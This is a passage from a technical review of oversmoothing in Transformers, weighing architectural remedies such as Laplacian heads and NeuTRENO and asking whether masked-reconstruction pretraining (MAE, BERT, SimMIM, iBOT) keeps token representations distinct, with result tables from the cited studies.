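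Another approach came from image denoising. Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2023), in *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals*, showed that a symmetric form of attention is one step of a method that reduces the weighted squared differences between tokens. Denoising methods usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original image, so they added a matching correction to attention and called the result NeuTRENO:

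uᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ + λ(vᵢ⁰ − vᵢ)

Here vᵢ⁰ is token i's value vector in the first layer. With λ = 0.4 and no skip connection, the three tokens reach 2.4, 2 and 1.6 after one layer and stay there, whereas ordinary attention would bring them all to 2.

Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, replaced A with a learned combination called a graph filter:

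w₀I + w₁A + w_K Aᴷ

The identity matrix I leaves each token as it is, and Aᴷ applies the same attention K times. To save computation, the filter replaces Aᴷ with the approximation A + (K − 1)(A² − A), which can be far off. In the example, three rounds of attention multiply the deviations by 0.064, but the approximation multiplies them by −0.08. The last term is therefore better understood as another mixture of A and A² than as repeated attention. Since the learned coefficients can be positive or negative, the filter can smooth tokens or sharpen their differences.

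The table gives the main results. ADE20K is a segmentation dataset of labelled scenes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnScale | ImageNet accuracy, 12-layer DeiT-S | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| FeatScale | The same | 79.8% | 80.9% |
| Graph filter | The same | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| NeuTRENO | ImageNet accuracy, a weaker DeiT | 72.2% | 73.0% |
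| NeuTRENO | ADE20K segmentation, mIoU | 35.7 | 37.2 |
| NeuTRENO | WikiText-103 perplexity | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| Centred attention | PASCAL VOC object maps, mIoU | 28.1 | 56.1 |

Three of the changes also lowered token similarity in the deeper layers of trained networks. Similarity reached about 0.9 in the last two layers of Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary DeiT models, and NeuTRENO brought it well below that. FeatScale and the graph filter had the same effect in DeiT-S.

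### Whether less smoothing explains the gains

The gains shrank with depth. In a 24-layer DeiT-S, AttnScale added 0.6 points and FeatScale 0.8, compared with 0.9 and 1.1 at 12 layers. The 24-layer gains may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues measured them against their own training run of the baseline, which reached 80.5%, while the previously reported accuracy was 81.0%. The graph filter's gain also fell, from 1.3 points to 1.0. The smoothing explanation predicts that gains should grow with depth, but these results don't refute it, because a stronger baseline leaves less room for improvement.

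The gains also vary between studies and tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues tried FeatScale on their weaker DeiT, it added less than 0.2 points. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the graph filter on three text datasets, average perplexity barely changed, going from 18.81 to 18.76.

Centred attention provides the best evidence that smoothing does harm, because it was tested on a task that depends on differences between patches. Ali and colleagues trained a classifier using only image-level labels, then extracted maps of the patches that contributed to each label. Centring doubled the maps' score. With a second classifier attached to an intermediate layer, the uncentred network produced maps that scored 57.8 at that layer and 26.3 at the final layer. The last layers evidently lost much of the information about where the objects were, as oversmoothing would predict. Centring helped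 much less when the network had a trained segmentation decoder and additional losses, raising the score from 68.9 to 71.8. The link to smoothing is also indirect, since the rank measurements come from untrained networks.

A successor to NeuTRENO makes it possible to separate some of these effects. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, mixed the first layer's values into those of later layers before attention averages them, and called the model ResFormer. They compared several variants in language models with 8 layers and 82 million parameters:

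| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.739 |
| NeuTRENO | 2.720 |
| ResFormer, equal parts first-layer and current values | 2.712 |
| First-layer values added after attention, without averaging | 3.137 |
| Last three layers use only first-layer values | 2.696 |

The variant that adds each token's own first-layer value without averaging should do the most to keep tokens distinct, yet it performed by far the worst. Its coefficient was fixed, and a smaller one might have done less damage. Still, the result suggests that later layers benefit from averaging early information, not only from preserving it token by token. The last variant has three fewer value matrices than the standard model, so extra parameters cannot explain its lower loss.

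From the second layer onwards, ResFormer's token representations needed more principal components than the standard model's to account for 99% of their variance. In this case, the better model's representations also had a higher rank.

### Laplacian heads

Zhang and Papyan took the opposite approach in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*. They replaced the attention matrix A with I − A in some or all heads, which adds no parameters. A Laplacian head therefore outputs each token's own value minus the usual weighted average.

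The three-token example shows how this differs from the earlier changes. With a skip connection and a value weight w, one layer multiplies the mean and the deviations by these factors:

| Head | Mean | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + w | 1 + 0.4w |
| AttnScale, ω = 1 | 1 + w | 1 + 0.8w |
| Centred | 1 | 1 + 0.4w |
| Laplacian | 1 | 1 + 0.6w |

A Laplacian head with w = −1 shrinks the deviations to 0.4 times their size and leaves the mean alone. With w = 0.5, it enlarges them by 30%. Training determines the sign, so the network can smooth or sharpen without also rescaling what the tokens have in common. (The mean stays exactly fixed only because the weights in the example are symmetric.)

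Zhang and Papyan tested the heads on three kinds of task. The models in each comparison had the same number of parameters and the same training recipe, and the results are averages over three or four random seeds.

The image classification experiments used ViT-B, which has 12 heads per layer. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.73% with three Laplacian heads per layer and to 82.32% with twelve. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 75.12% to 77.04% with twelve. These comparisons use stochastic depth, a form of regularisation that skips random layers during training, at the strength that worked best for the ordinary model. Laplacian heads also improved accuracy at the other strengths tested.

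Their language models had 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters. Prediction was best when every head was Laplacian. The loss, in bits per byte of text, fell from 0.8775 to 0.8741 in the smallest model, from 0.7624 to 0.7570 in the middle one and from 0.6850 to 0.6790 in the largest. The relative improvement grew with model size, from 0.4% to 0.9%, although the larger models also trained on more text.

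For self-supervised learning, they trained ViT-S, with six heads per layer, using DINO's self-distillation, iBOT's latent reconstruction, and a loss that spreads out the vectors of different images. They then froze the network and trained linear classifiers on its representations.

| Laplacian heads per layer | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.08% | 30.27 |
| 1 | 73.05% | 31.05 |
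| 3 | 73.34% | 32.11 |
| 5 | 73.12% | 31.83 |
| 6 | 72.94% | 30.04 |

In the ImageNet classifiers, token similarity rose more steeply with depth as the number of Laplacian heads increased. In the ordinary ViT-B it stayed low at every depth, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.9 in DeiT. Not all image classifiers therefore have high similarity in their last layers, and the earlier remedies may address a problem that some of them do not have.

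The evidence of smoothing is weaker for the language and self-supervised models. For these models, Zhang and Papyan subtracted the mean token and counted the directions needed to explain 99% or 99.9% of the remaining variance. Laplacian heads reduced this count, which shows that the tokens had a lower effective rank but not that they were more similar to each other.

Their explanation is that the tokens collapse in a way that suits the task. For image classification, they split the total variance into variance between the tokens of one image, between images of one class, and between classes. Laplacian heads sharply reduced the share within images and increased the share between classes. The class averages also moved closer to neural collapse, an arrangement in which they are equally far apart. In the language models, tokens that precede the same next word became easier to separate from the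 rest. In the self-supervised models, the three leading directions of variation followed the outlines of objects more closely.

More smoothing is not always better, however. In the ImageNet comparison above, similarity kept rising beyond three Laplacian heads but accuracy did not. In the self-supervised models, segmentation improved by 1.8 points with three heads but fell slightly below the baseline with six. The difference from the baseline is well within the variation between seeds, but the loss of the earlier gain suggests that smoothing helps dense tasks only up to a point.

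### Averaging that removes noise and averaging that removes signal

Research on graph networks provides a precise account of this limit. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, studied random graphs with two groups of nodes. Each node has a number that equals its group's average plus noise, and the task is to identify its group. Nodes connect with probability p within a group and with a lower probability q across groups. Replacing each node's number with the average over its neighbours has two effects. It reduces the noise, and it multiplies the gap between the group averages by

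(p − q) / (p + q)

Suppose the gap and the standard deviation of the noise are both 1. The best possible classifier then misclassifies 31% of nodes. If each node has ten neighbours, nine of them from its own group, one round of averaging reduces the gap only to 0.8 but the noise to 0.32, so the error falls to 10%.

Each further round shrinks the remaining gap by a fifth. The noise stops falling once each node has received information from the whole graph, because nothing new is left to average. With 1,000 nodes, the noise can't go below 0.032. After 20 rounds the gap is about 0.012, and even at that minimum noise the error is back to about 43%. Smoothing becomes oversmoothing when the shrinking gap raises the error more than the falling noise lowers it. Wu and colleagues show that the number of layers before this happens grows very slowly with the size of the graph.

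Keriven's *Not too little, not too much* (2022) proves a similar trade-off for linear graph networks. Averaging can shrink noisy directions faster than informative ones, and it can draw the members of each community together before the communities merge.

A Transformer learns which tokens to average. Attention that goes mainly to tokens with the same correct answer corresponds to a ratio near 1, so it removes noise and does little harm. Averaging across a whole photograph is therefore fairly safe in image classification, but in segmentation, averaging across an object's boundary removes the difference that the task needs. The data may matter too. *ParaFormer* (2025), a study of Transformers for graphs, argues that image and text models are relatively immune to oversmoothing because their representations are already smooth.

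The same analysis shows that preserving differences can have a drawback. Some graph networks add a fraction of each node's original features back at every layer, much as NeuTRENO and ResFormer reuse first-layer values. This keeps the groups apart at any depth, but it also keeps some of the original noise. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, these networks performed better than ordinary ones at large depths, but on large graphs and graphs with strong communities, their best accuracy was lower than that of an ordinary network with fewer layers.

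### What else the changes affect

The Laplacian head is a special case of the graph filter, with w₀ = 1, w₁ = −1 and w_K = 0. Both improved ImageNet accuracy by about 1.3 points, but the filter lowered token similarity in DeiT-S, while Laplacian heads raised it in ViT-B. The models and training recipes differ, but lower similarity can't explain both gains.

A simpler explanation is that both changes let a head use a token's own value separately from the average. NeuTRENO does this too, through the term −λvᵢ. An ordinary head can do so only by making the token attend to itself, which requires large query and key weights. If this explanation is right, models should improve whether the tokens end up more alike or less alike. One could test this by including the extra term but restricting its sign, so that one set of models can only smooth and another can only sharpen.

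Ordinary Transformers may not strictly need such a term to avoid oversmoothing. Súkeník and colleagues show that, with skip connections and normalisation, suitable value weights can prevent oversmoothing for any single input, even under uniform attention. It is harder to establish whether one choice of weights can do so for all the inputs a model receives. The modifications may therefore help by making good solutions easier to learn.

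Faster optimisation is also hard to rule out as an explanation. Very similar tokens weaken the gradients for queries and keys, so a change that makes tokens less similar early in training could speed up learning even if similarity did no harm in the finished model. Zhou and colleagues tested one version of this explanation for ResFormer, which roughly doubles the gradient for the first layer's value weights. Doubling the learning rate for those weights in a standard Transformer brought no significant improvement, and ResFormer kept its advantage at all five learning rates they tried. These controls make faster learning an unlikely explanation for ResFormer's advantage, but they do not cover the other modifications.

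Training difficulties can also make deep networks perform poorly, which can be mistaken for oversmoothing. Wu and colleagues gave each layer of a graph network a single learnable number, which multiplies signal and noise equally and so cannot change the best achievable accuracy. Yet networks with these numbers deteriorated at a smaller depth than networks without them. On three citation graphs, ordinary learned weights made little difference in shallow models but greatly reduced accuracy beyond ten layers.

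The experiments therefore show that greater similarity between tokens does not always make a model worse. The evidence that it does harm is strongest in dense tasks, where centred attention recovered lost object maps and NeuTRENO improved segmentation. However, no experiment has yet changed similarity while holding optimisation and expressive power fixed.

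## The argument that reconstruction keeps tokens apart

An image classifier that averages its token vectors before choosing a label can work just as well if all the tokens are identical. A model that reconstructs hidden parts of its input has to give a different output for each part. From this contrast, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training Objective*, concluded that masked reconstruction counteracts oversmoothing. The argument runs as follows:

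1. Different positions have different targets.
2. Identical token vectors give identical predictions, unless position or some other path supplies the difference.
3. A model can therefore reach a low loss only if its token vectors differ at the layer where the loss applies.

### What the two losses require

The best-known form of pixel reconstruction is MAE, which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. It hides 75% of an image's patches and minimises the squared error of the predicted pixels:

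L_pixel = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over the hidden patches i in M

Here xᵢ holds the true pixel values of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones. Models such as BERT predict hidden words instead:

L_word = −Σ log p(wᵢ), summed over the hidden positions i, with p(w) = exp(e_w·hᵢ) / Σ_w′ exp(e_w′·hᵢ)

In this formula, hᵢ is the final token vector at position i, wᵢ is the hidden word, and e_w is a learned vector for each word w in the vocabulary.

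If a model computes each prediction only from the final vector at that position, two hidden positions with identical vectors get the same prediction. If the two patches are single numbers, 0 and 10, the best shared prediction is 5, and the mean squared error is at least 25. If they are two different words, their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average loss is at least 0.69 per word.

The pixel case generalises. Let T be the matrix of targets for one image, P the matrix of predictions and E the summed squared error. With d as the distance from identical rows, the triangle inequality gives

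d(P) ≥ d(T) − √E

To bring the mean squared error down to 1 in the example, the two predictions must be at least 8 apart.

The predictions therefore have to differ, but the tokens can still have a cosine similarity of almost 1, like the earlier pair (1000, 1) and (1000, −1). A final linear map that multiplies the second coordinate by 5 and adds 5 turns this pair into 10 and 0. A linear map can't create new directions, so after subtracting the mean, the tokens must vary in at least as many directions as the predictions. Reconstructing varied patches well thus requires a high rank at that layer, but the differences between tokens can be tiny compared with what they share.

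Xue and colleagues also made the argument mathematically, using Wang and colleagues' bound on how much tokens can still differ after a layer of attention. Filling the hidden patches with a constant removes some of the variation between patches, and a good reconstruction restores it. They reasoned that training must therefore raise the bound, which grows with the query-key and value weights. In most layers, these weights were indeed larger in a network trained as an MAE than in the same network trained to classify.

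A higher upper bound allows more variation to survive but does not guarantee it. Larger value weights also enlarge the part that all tokens share. The derivation also assumes that hidden patches pass through the whole network as constant vectors and that the loss compares the last layer with the original input, but neither is true of MAE.

### Position and the decoder

In BERT and the image model SimMIM, a mask token (a learned vector that marks a hidden position) passes through every layer along with the visible tokens, and a simple output layer then makes the predictions. The loss applies only at the end, but it rules out exact collapse at any layer of these models, because later layers cannot separate identical tokens, even with position encodings that change the attention weights. Tokens can still become nearly identical, since later layers can enlarge small differences.

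MAE's encoder processes only the visible patches. A smaller decoder then receives the encoder's output, plus a copy of the same mask token for each hidden patch, and adds a position vector to every token. After training, users keep only the encoder.

This design allows another way to reconstruct images without distinct encoder tokens, and the argument holds only if that possibility is ruled out. An encoder could recognise which training image the visible patches come from and give every token the same vector, a code for that image. A sufficiently powerful decoder could then combine the code with each position vector to produce the right pixels, so the loss would be zero even though the encoder's tokens were identical.

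Limited capacity makes it unrealistic to encode an image in identical tokens. With the large encoder of He and colleagues, the 49 visible patches each produce a token with 1,024 coordinates, so the decoder has 50,176 numbers from which to predict the 112,896 pixel values of the 147 hidden patches. If all the tokens were identical, the decoder would have only 1,024 distinct numbers. Different tokens therefore make it much easier to transmit detail, which is a weaker but more plausible claim than saying the loss requires them.

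The decoder affects how much detail the encoder's last layer has to transmit, and in what form. He and colleagues tried decoders with 1 to 12 blocks. Going from one block to eight raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning the whole encoder hardly changed (84.8% and 84.9%). They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deeper decoder moves this specialisation out of the encoder. If so, the loss most directly constrains the decoder's layers, which users discard after pretraining.

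### Visible tokens

Both losses above count errors only at hidden positions. In a BERT-style model, the final vectors at visible positions are not used in any prediction, so the loss would be the same if they were all identical. (BERT's original recipe also trains on a few positions where the word is left in place or replaced at random.) The same weights process hidden and visible tokens, which may keep the visible ones distinct as a side effect, but the loss does not measure this. In MAE, the loss does depend on the encoder's vectors for visible tokens, because the decoder has no other information about the image.

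Extending the loss to visible patches seems an obvious remedy. When He and colleagues did this for pixels, accuracy fell by about half a point. The video model V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts features instead of pixels, uses a loss of this kind:

L = error at hidden positions + λ · error at visible positions

*Human-JEPA* (2026) attributes V-JEPA 2.1's good features for dense tasks to the second term. But *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) added the same term to another model that predicts features, and adding this term alone lowered every score. The benefit evidently depends on the rest of the training method.

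### Targets that are themselves alike

Pixel targets are fixed and usually vary across an image, though two patches of clear sky may be almost the same. In latent reconstruction, the targets are features from a network that is usually learning at the same time, so the model can also lower its loss by making the targets easier to predict.

In *Towards Latent Masked Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Wei, Gupta and Morgado (2024) trained a model like MAE on 100 ImageNet categories, but with features as targets, and let the loss adjust both the predictions and the targets. The model soon gave every image the same features. The average cosine similarity between images reached 1.00, and nearest-neighbour classification was 0.9% accurate, which is about chance. When the targets came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, similarity fell to 0.50 and accuracy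 rose to 18.8%. Both were higher for MAE itself, at 0.67 and 30.0%.

These similarities are between whole images, so they measure collapse across inputs. To discourage similar features within an image, Wei and colleagues replaced the squared error with a matching task. The prediction for each hidden patch has to be closer to its own target than to the targets of the other hidden patches in the image. If all 147 targets were identical, no model could match them better than chance. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.0%, the same as for MAE.

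Features of neighbouring patches are more alike than their pixels, so a model can often predict a hidden patch by copying from a visible neighbour. Hiding 90% of the patches instead of 75% leaves fewer neighbours to copy from, and it raised the accuracy further, to 53.3%. Adding a loss term that kept the average similarity between patches near a chosen value raised it by about two more points. These are all classification scores, so they are only indirect evidence about how distinct the patches were.

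Decoder depth mattered here too. Accuracy was 63.3% with three layers, the best version, and 35.9% with eight. Wei and colleagues argue that a deep decoder does work that the encoder should do.

iBOT avoids collapse by combining latent reconstruction with self-distillation on whole images. According to *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), the reconstruction part fails to learn useful features without the other loss. The paper also describes a failure called positional collapse, in which the features come to encode where a patch is instead of what it contains. In the extreme case, the model predicts each hidden patch's position and reaches a loss of zero. Every position then has a different target and a different token, so token similarity could be low, yet the tokens carry no information about the image. The remedy was to assign the targets in such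 a way that they reveal nothing about position.

### What one layer of attention learns

The premises cover what a low loss requires, but not whether training achieves one. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove that it does in a simple model.

Each artificial image consists of several areas, and all the patches in an area have the same content. One global area, such as the sky, covers many more patches than any local area, such as a bird. The network is a single attention head whose value matrix is fixed to the identity. Training changes only the combined query-key matrix. This matrix starts at zero, so at first every patch attends equally to all patches and gets the same output.

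With masked reconstruction, each patch learns to attend to its own area. For example, when a patch showing part of a bird is masked, only its position vector identifies it, so the attention head has to learn which features tend to occur at which positions. The head then copies the bird from the visible patches. With contrastive learning, patches at every position learn to attend mainly to the global area, even when that area is only moderately larger than the others.

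The proof supports a link between the training objective and how much attention weights differ between tokens. These differences matter because tokens with the same attention weights get the same output.

But the result cannot show what happens with depth, because a single layer averages only once. Tokens that attend mostly within their own areas could still merge gradually if each layer mixed in a little information from other areas. The model also has no skip connections or feed-forward layers.

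### Dimensions reserved for mask tokens

*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) presents theory suggesting that training a model to predict masked words benefits the masked positions partly at the expense of the visible ones.

The argument starts with a table that has one row for every hidden position in a large collection of texts and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the word belongs in that position. Language is varied enough for this table to have a very high rank. The model approximates the table, up to a constant for each row, by the product HEᵀ, where H contains the final vectors at the hidden positions and E contains the word vectors. A product cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so H must also have a high rank.

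At the input, each masked position holds only the mask vector plus a position vector, so texts of up to 512 tokens allow at most 512 different inputs at these positions. Meng and colleagues argue that the position vectors span even fewer dimensions. The rank of the mask tokens therefore has to rise from the first layer to the last. But this rank is measured over many texts, so it does not show how distinct the tokens are within one text.

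This guarantee does not extend to the visible words. Meng and colleagues tried to prove that at some layer, the mask tokens must occupy directions that the real tokens do not. They assumed the opposite, that every mask token is a combination of real tokens, and derived a cubic bound like that of Dong and colleagues, with a constant that also depends on how the mask tokens combine the real ones. If the real tokens start close enough together, they converge to rank one and so do the mask tokens, which contradicts the need for a high rank.

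The proof covers only single-head attention, without feed-forward layers, skip connections or normalisation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the first two omissions. This limited scope is a serious problem because the earlier theorems imply that all tokens in such a network converge, including the mask tokens, whether or not the mask tokens are combinations of the real ones. The contradiction would therefore arise even without the assumption the proof is meant to refute. The derivation also repeats the step in Dong and colleagues' proof that holds only when the attention scores within a row are close together.

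The measurements are more convincing. Meng and colleagues ran RoBERTa, a 12-layer BERT-type model with 768 dimensions, on about five million tokens of text. They computed the effective rank with a 90% threshold, first with 15% of the words masked and then with the original text. The rank was lower for the original text in almost all layers, and the gap was larger in the deeper ones. The rank of the mask tokens alone rose with depth, as predicted. These ranks, too, are computed over tokens from many texts, so they could fall even if the tokens within each text stayed distinct.

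### Removing mask tokens from the encoder

To free these dimensions, Meng and colleagues adapted MAE to text. In their model, MAE-LM, the encoder processes only the visible words, and a four-layer decoder fills in the hidden ones. This closed the rank gap, and the advantage persisted after fine-tuning on a language-understanding task. The table compares MAE-LM with RoBERTa on GLUE, a set of eight such tasks, and on the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0.

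| Training text | Model | GLUE average | SQuAD 2.0, exact answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | RoBERTa, retrained | 85.2 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| 16 GB | MAE-LM | 86.1 | 81.1 | 84.1 |
| 160 GB | RoBERTa, published | 86.4 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| 160 GB | MAE-LM | 87.8 | 83.5 | 86.5 |

The comparison on 16 GB is more reliable because Meng and colleagues trained both models under the same conditions. About half of the GLUE gain comes from a single task with only 2,500 training examples. The SQuAD gain is larger, at almost three points.

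Variants of the smaller model help to explain the gain:

| Variant | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Mask tokens in the encoder, no decoder | 85.2 |
| Mask tokens in the encoder, with decoder | 85.1 |
| The same, but the decoder gets fresh mask tokens | 85.9 |
| Random words instead of mask tokens | 85.1 |
| No mask tokens in the encoder (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |
| MAE-LM with a six-layer decoder | 84.8 |

The variant with fresh mask tokens is the most informative. Its encoder still processes mask tokens, but the decoder discards their vectors and has to predict the hidden words from the vectors of the visible ones. This variant achieves most of the gain. He and colleagues had found that mask tokens in an image encoder cut linear-probing accuracy from 73.5% to 59.6%, and suggested that the cause was a mismatch between training, where the encoder sees mask tokens, and use, where it never does. The text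 variant has the same mismatch, so it can't be the main reason for the difference in GLUE scores.

A more likely explanation is that reconstruction improves the visible tokens' vectors when the decoder has to rely on them for its predictions. The low score with a six-layer decoder also fits this explanation, since a stronger decoder depends less on good encoder vectors. But the differences are small, and Meng and colleagues did not measure token similarity within a text. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence that reconstruction helps the model use its dimensions better than that it protects against oversmoothing.

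### Collapse across images

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* that pixel reconstruction can also leave dimensions unused. They first prove that pixel reconstruction rules out complete collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same vector. If this happened, the loss could not fall below the variance of the hidden patches over the training data. Unlike learned features, pixels stay fixed during training, so the model cannot reduce this variance.

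However, even perfect reconstruction does not guarantee a high rank. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each image consists of one patch repeated many times, with a different patch for each image. The encoder represents image i by the vector Qᵢv, where v is the same for all images and Qᵢ is a number that identifies the image. The decoder converts each number back into the right patch, so reconstruction is perfect even though all the representations lie on one line. The example is extreme, since a real decoder could hardly distinguish a million images by a single number.

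They also identify a way the loss can reduce variety in the features. When two different sets of visible patches have the same hidden patches as their target, the loss pulls their predictions together, much like contrastive learning without the part that pushes different images apart. In an MAE trained on 100 ImageNet categories, the effective rank of the features fell during training. The untrained network had more large singular values than the trained one, so a high rank alone doesn't make features useful.

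Their remedy adds the missing repulsion:

L = L_pixel + λ · E[(f(x)·f(x′))²]

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the encoder's features for two independently chosen sets of visible patches, and E is the average over such pairs. The added term is smallest when the features are perpendicular. With λ = 0.01, the term raised the effective rank considerably. Linear accuracy improved from 61.2% to 67.5% on the 100 categories and from 55.4% to 58.5% on full ImageNet, both with a ViT-Base encoder. With λ = 0.1, accuracy on the 100 categories dropped to 45.1%.

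The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on the same data (82.9% without the term and 83.0% with it on the full ImageNet). Longer training might also reduce it. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary MAE with a large encoder reached a linear accuracy of 62.2% after 200 epochs, compared with the 73.5% that He and colleagues obtained after 800.

The added term mostly compares features from different images and does not separately compare the patches within one image. It could therefore spread the images' features over more dimensions without making the tokens within each image less similar.

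## Vision models trained with and without masked prediction

The theory describes what a reconstruction loss rewards, but not how distinct the tokens are in networks trained with one. Researchers often cite a comparison in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) in favour of masked reconstruction. The paper analyses two published ViT-B/16 networks, which have 12 layers and split images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Both were trained on ImageNet, MoCo v3 by contrastive learning and SimMIM by pixel reconstruction.

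### Attention that hardly depends on the token

In the later layers of MoCo v3, tokens from different parts of a photograph had almost the same attention map, which traced the main object. SimMIM's tokens attended mainly to nearby and similar patches. Park and colleagues quantified this with the normalised mutual information between the position q of the token that attends and the position k that it attends to:

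NMI = I(q, k) / √( H(q) · H(k) )

H is the entropy, and I measures how much knowing q helps predict k. All positions q are equally likely, and the attention weights give the probability of each k given q. NMI is 0 if every token has the same attention weights and 1 if each token attends only to itself. In the earlier two-token example, with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), it is 0.07.

NMI was much lower in the later layers of MoCo v3 than in those of SimMIM. DINO resembled MoCo v3 in this respect, while the masked models MAE and BEiT resembled SimMIM.

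When all tokens share the same attention weights, attention adds the same vector to each token and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Park and colleagues observed nearly this behavior in the last layer of MoCo v3, where attention moved all 196 tokens of an image in unison. It moved the tokens of different images in different directions, which makes the images easier to classify. Their plot for SimMIM shows tokens moving individually, but it shows the first layer, so the two plots are not directly comparable.

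### Similarity, rank and spatial frequency

Other measurements, taken at every layer, show that the mean cosine similarity between tokens was higher in the later layers of MoCo v3 than in those of SimMIM. The outputs of different heads were also more alike, as were the representations before and after each attention layer. Using a larger network with more heads made SimMIM's heads more varied but hardly changed MoCo v3's.

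Park and colleagues also computed the singular values of each image's token matrix and tracked the 64th and 128th largest relative to the leading ones. These relative values rose through most of SimMIM's layers but stayed level or fell in MoCo v3, so MoCo v3's tokens were less varied within an image. When the researchers instead averaged each image's tokens into one vector and compared images, MoCo v3's vectors were spread over more directions than SimMIM's.

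The last comparison used a Fourier transform over the grid of patches. The highest frequencies, relative to the lowest, were stronger in SimMIM than in MoCo v3. "High frequency" here has its usual meaning of rapid change between neighbouring patches, whereas Wang and colleagues' theorem counts every pattern except a constant one as high frequency.

Tokens also became less varied in SimMIM's last few layers. Their singular values fell, and the last four layers weakened the high frequencies even though attention remained local. Park and colleagues attribute this to SimMIM's last layers having to act as its decoder. MAE's later encoder layers preserved the high frequencies, except for the last one. The study therefore supports the claim that pixel reconstruction produces more distinct tokens than contrastive learning, but not the claim that they stay equally distinct up to the output.

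### Distinct tokens and dense tasks

Park and colleagues concluded that contrastive models are unsuitable for dense tasks because their tokens are too similar. Masked models did better at detecting objects in COCO photographs, as this would predict, but an appendix reports that contrastive models did better at segmentation. The appendix also reports on a network trained on a weighted sum of the two losses, 0.8 times SimMIM's plus 0.2 times MoCo v3's.

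| Training loss | Species classification, accuracy | ADE20K segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 66.2 | 39.7 |
| Weighted sum | 68.8 | 42.2 |

MoCo v3 beat SimMIM by 4.3 points on segmentation, and a model trained with the combined loss scored higher than both. In the last layers of the combined model, attention depended little on the token and high frequencies weakened, much as in MoCo v3. Its early layers behaved more like SimMIM's. A network can segment well even if its last layers make tokens more alike, perhaps because the earlier layers have already extracted the local detail.

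### Two training recipes differ in more than the loss

MoCo v3 and SimMIM differ in more than their losses. MoCo v3 is trained to produce similar outputs for two crops of an image, which in itself discourages it from retaining information about position, while SimMIM is trained on a single view. The published networks were also trained separately, each with its own settings. Any of these differences could affect token similarity.

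In one experiment, Park and colleagues kept the contrastive loss but restricted each token's attention to a window around it. As the window shrank, accuracy with a linear classifier fell and accuracy after fine-tuning rose. Masked models typically differ from contrastive models in the same two ways. At least some of the difference between the two kinds of model may therefore depend on the range of attention, which can be changed without a reconstruction objective.

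A single part of the recipe can even change which model is better. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, compared MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO as frozen networks for object detection on COCO. The standard DINO recipe adds several small crops to the two large ones, and with these crops DINO beat MAE. Without them it fell slightly behind:

| Frozen network | Average precision | Small objects | Large objects |
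|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 18.7 | 39.9 |
| DINO without small crops | 30.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 |

MAE's advantage was confined to small objects, which fits the finding that its attention is more local.

It is also unclear how sharply the training objective divides these models. Shekhar and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether inputs that lie close together in one network also do so in another, and found MAE very different from both MoCo v3 and DINO. However, *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied CKA to the patch tokens of the last layer and found DINO, MAE and MoCo highly similar. BEiT was less similar to all three, although, like MAE, it predicts masked patches.

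### Adding iBOT to DINO

A better test changes only the masked objective. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of vision Transformer, from ViT-S with 12 layers to ViT-H with 32, using DINO with and without iBOT's latent reconstruction. Every run lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet, and the two runs of each size used the same data, crops and optimiser settings.

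Both versions train a student to match a teacher's output for the whole image. The iBOT version also hides between 10% and 50% of the patches in about half of the student's large crops. At each hidden position i, the student predicts the distribution qᵢ that the teacher assigns to the visible patch, over 131,072 learned categories:

L_patch = −Σₖ qᵢₖ log pᵢₖ, averaged over the hidden positions i

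Here pᵢ is the student's prediction. Each cell of the table gives the score without iBOT, then with it. On DAVIS, a video benchmark, the frozen network tracks an object by matching patches between frames. Copydays tests whether the network can find altered copies of a photograph.

| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest-neighbour accuracy | 70.9 → 71.3 | 76.4 → 77.0 | 79.4 → 80.4 | 74.5 → 78.1 |
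| PASCAL VOC segmentation, mIoU | 53.1 → 56.0 | 65.6 → 67.9 | 71.9 → 79.6 | 72.9 → 82.0 |
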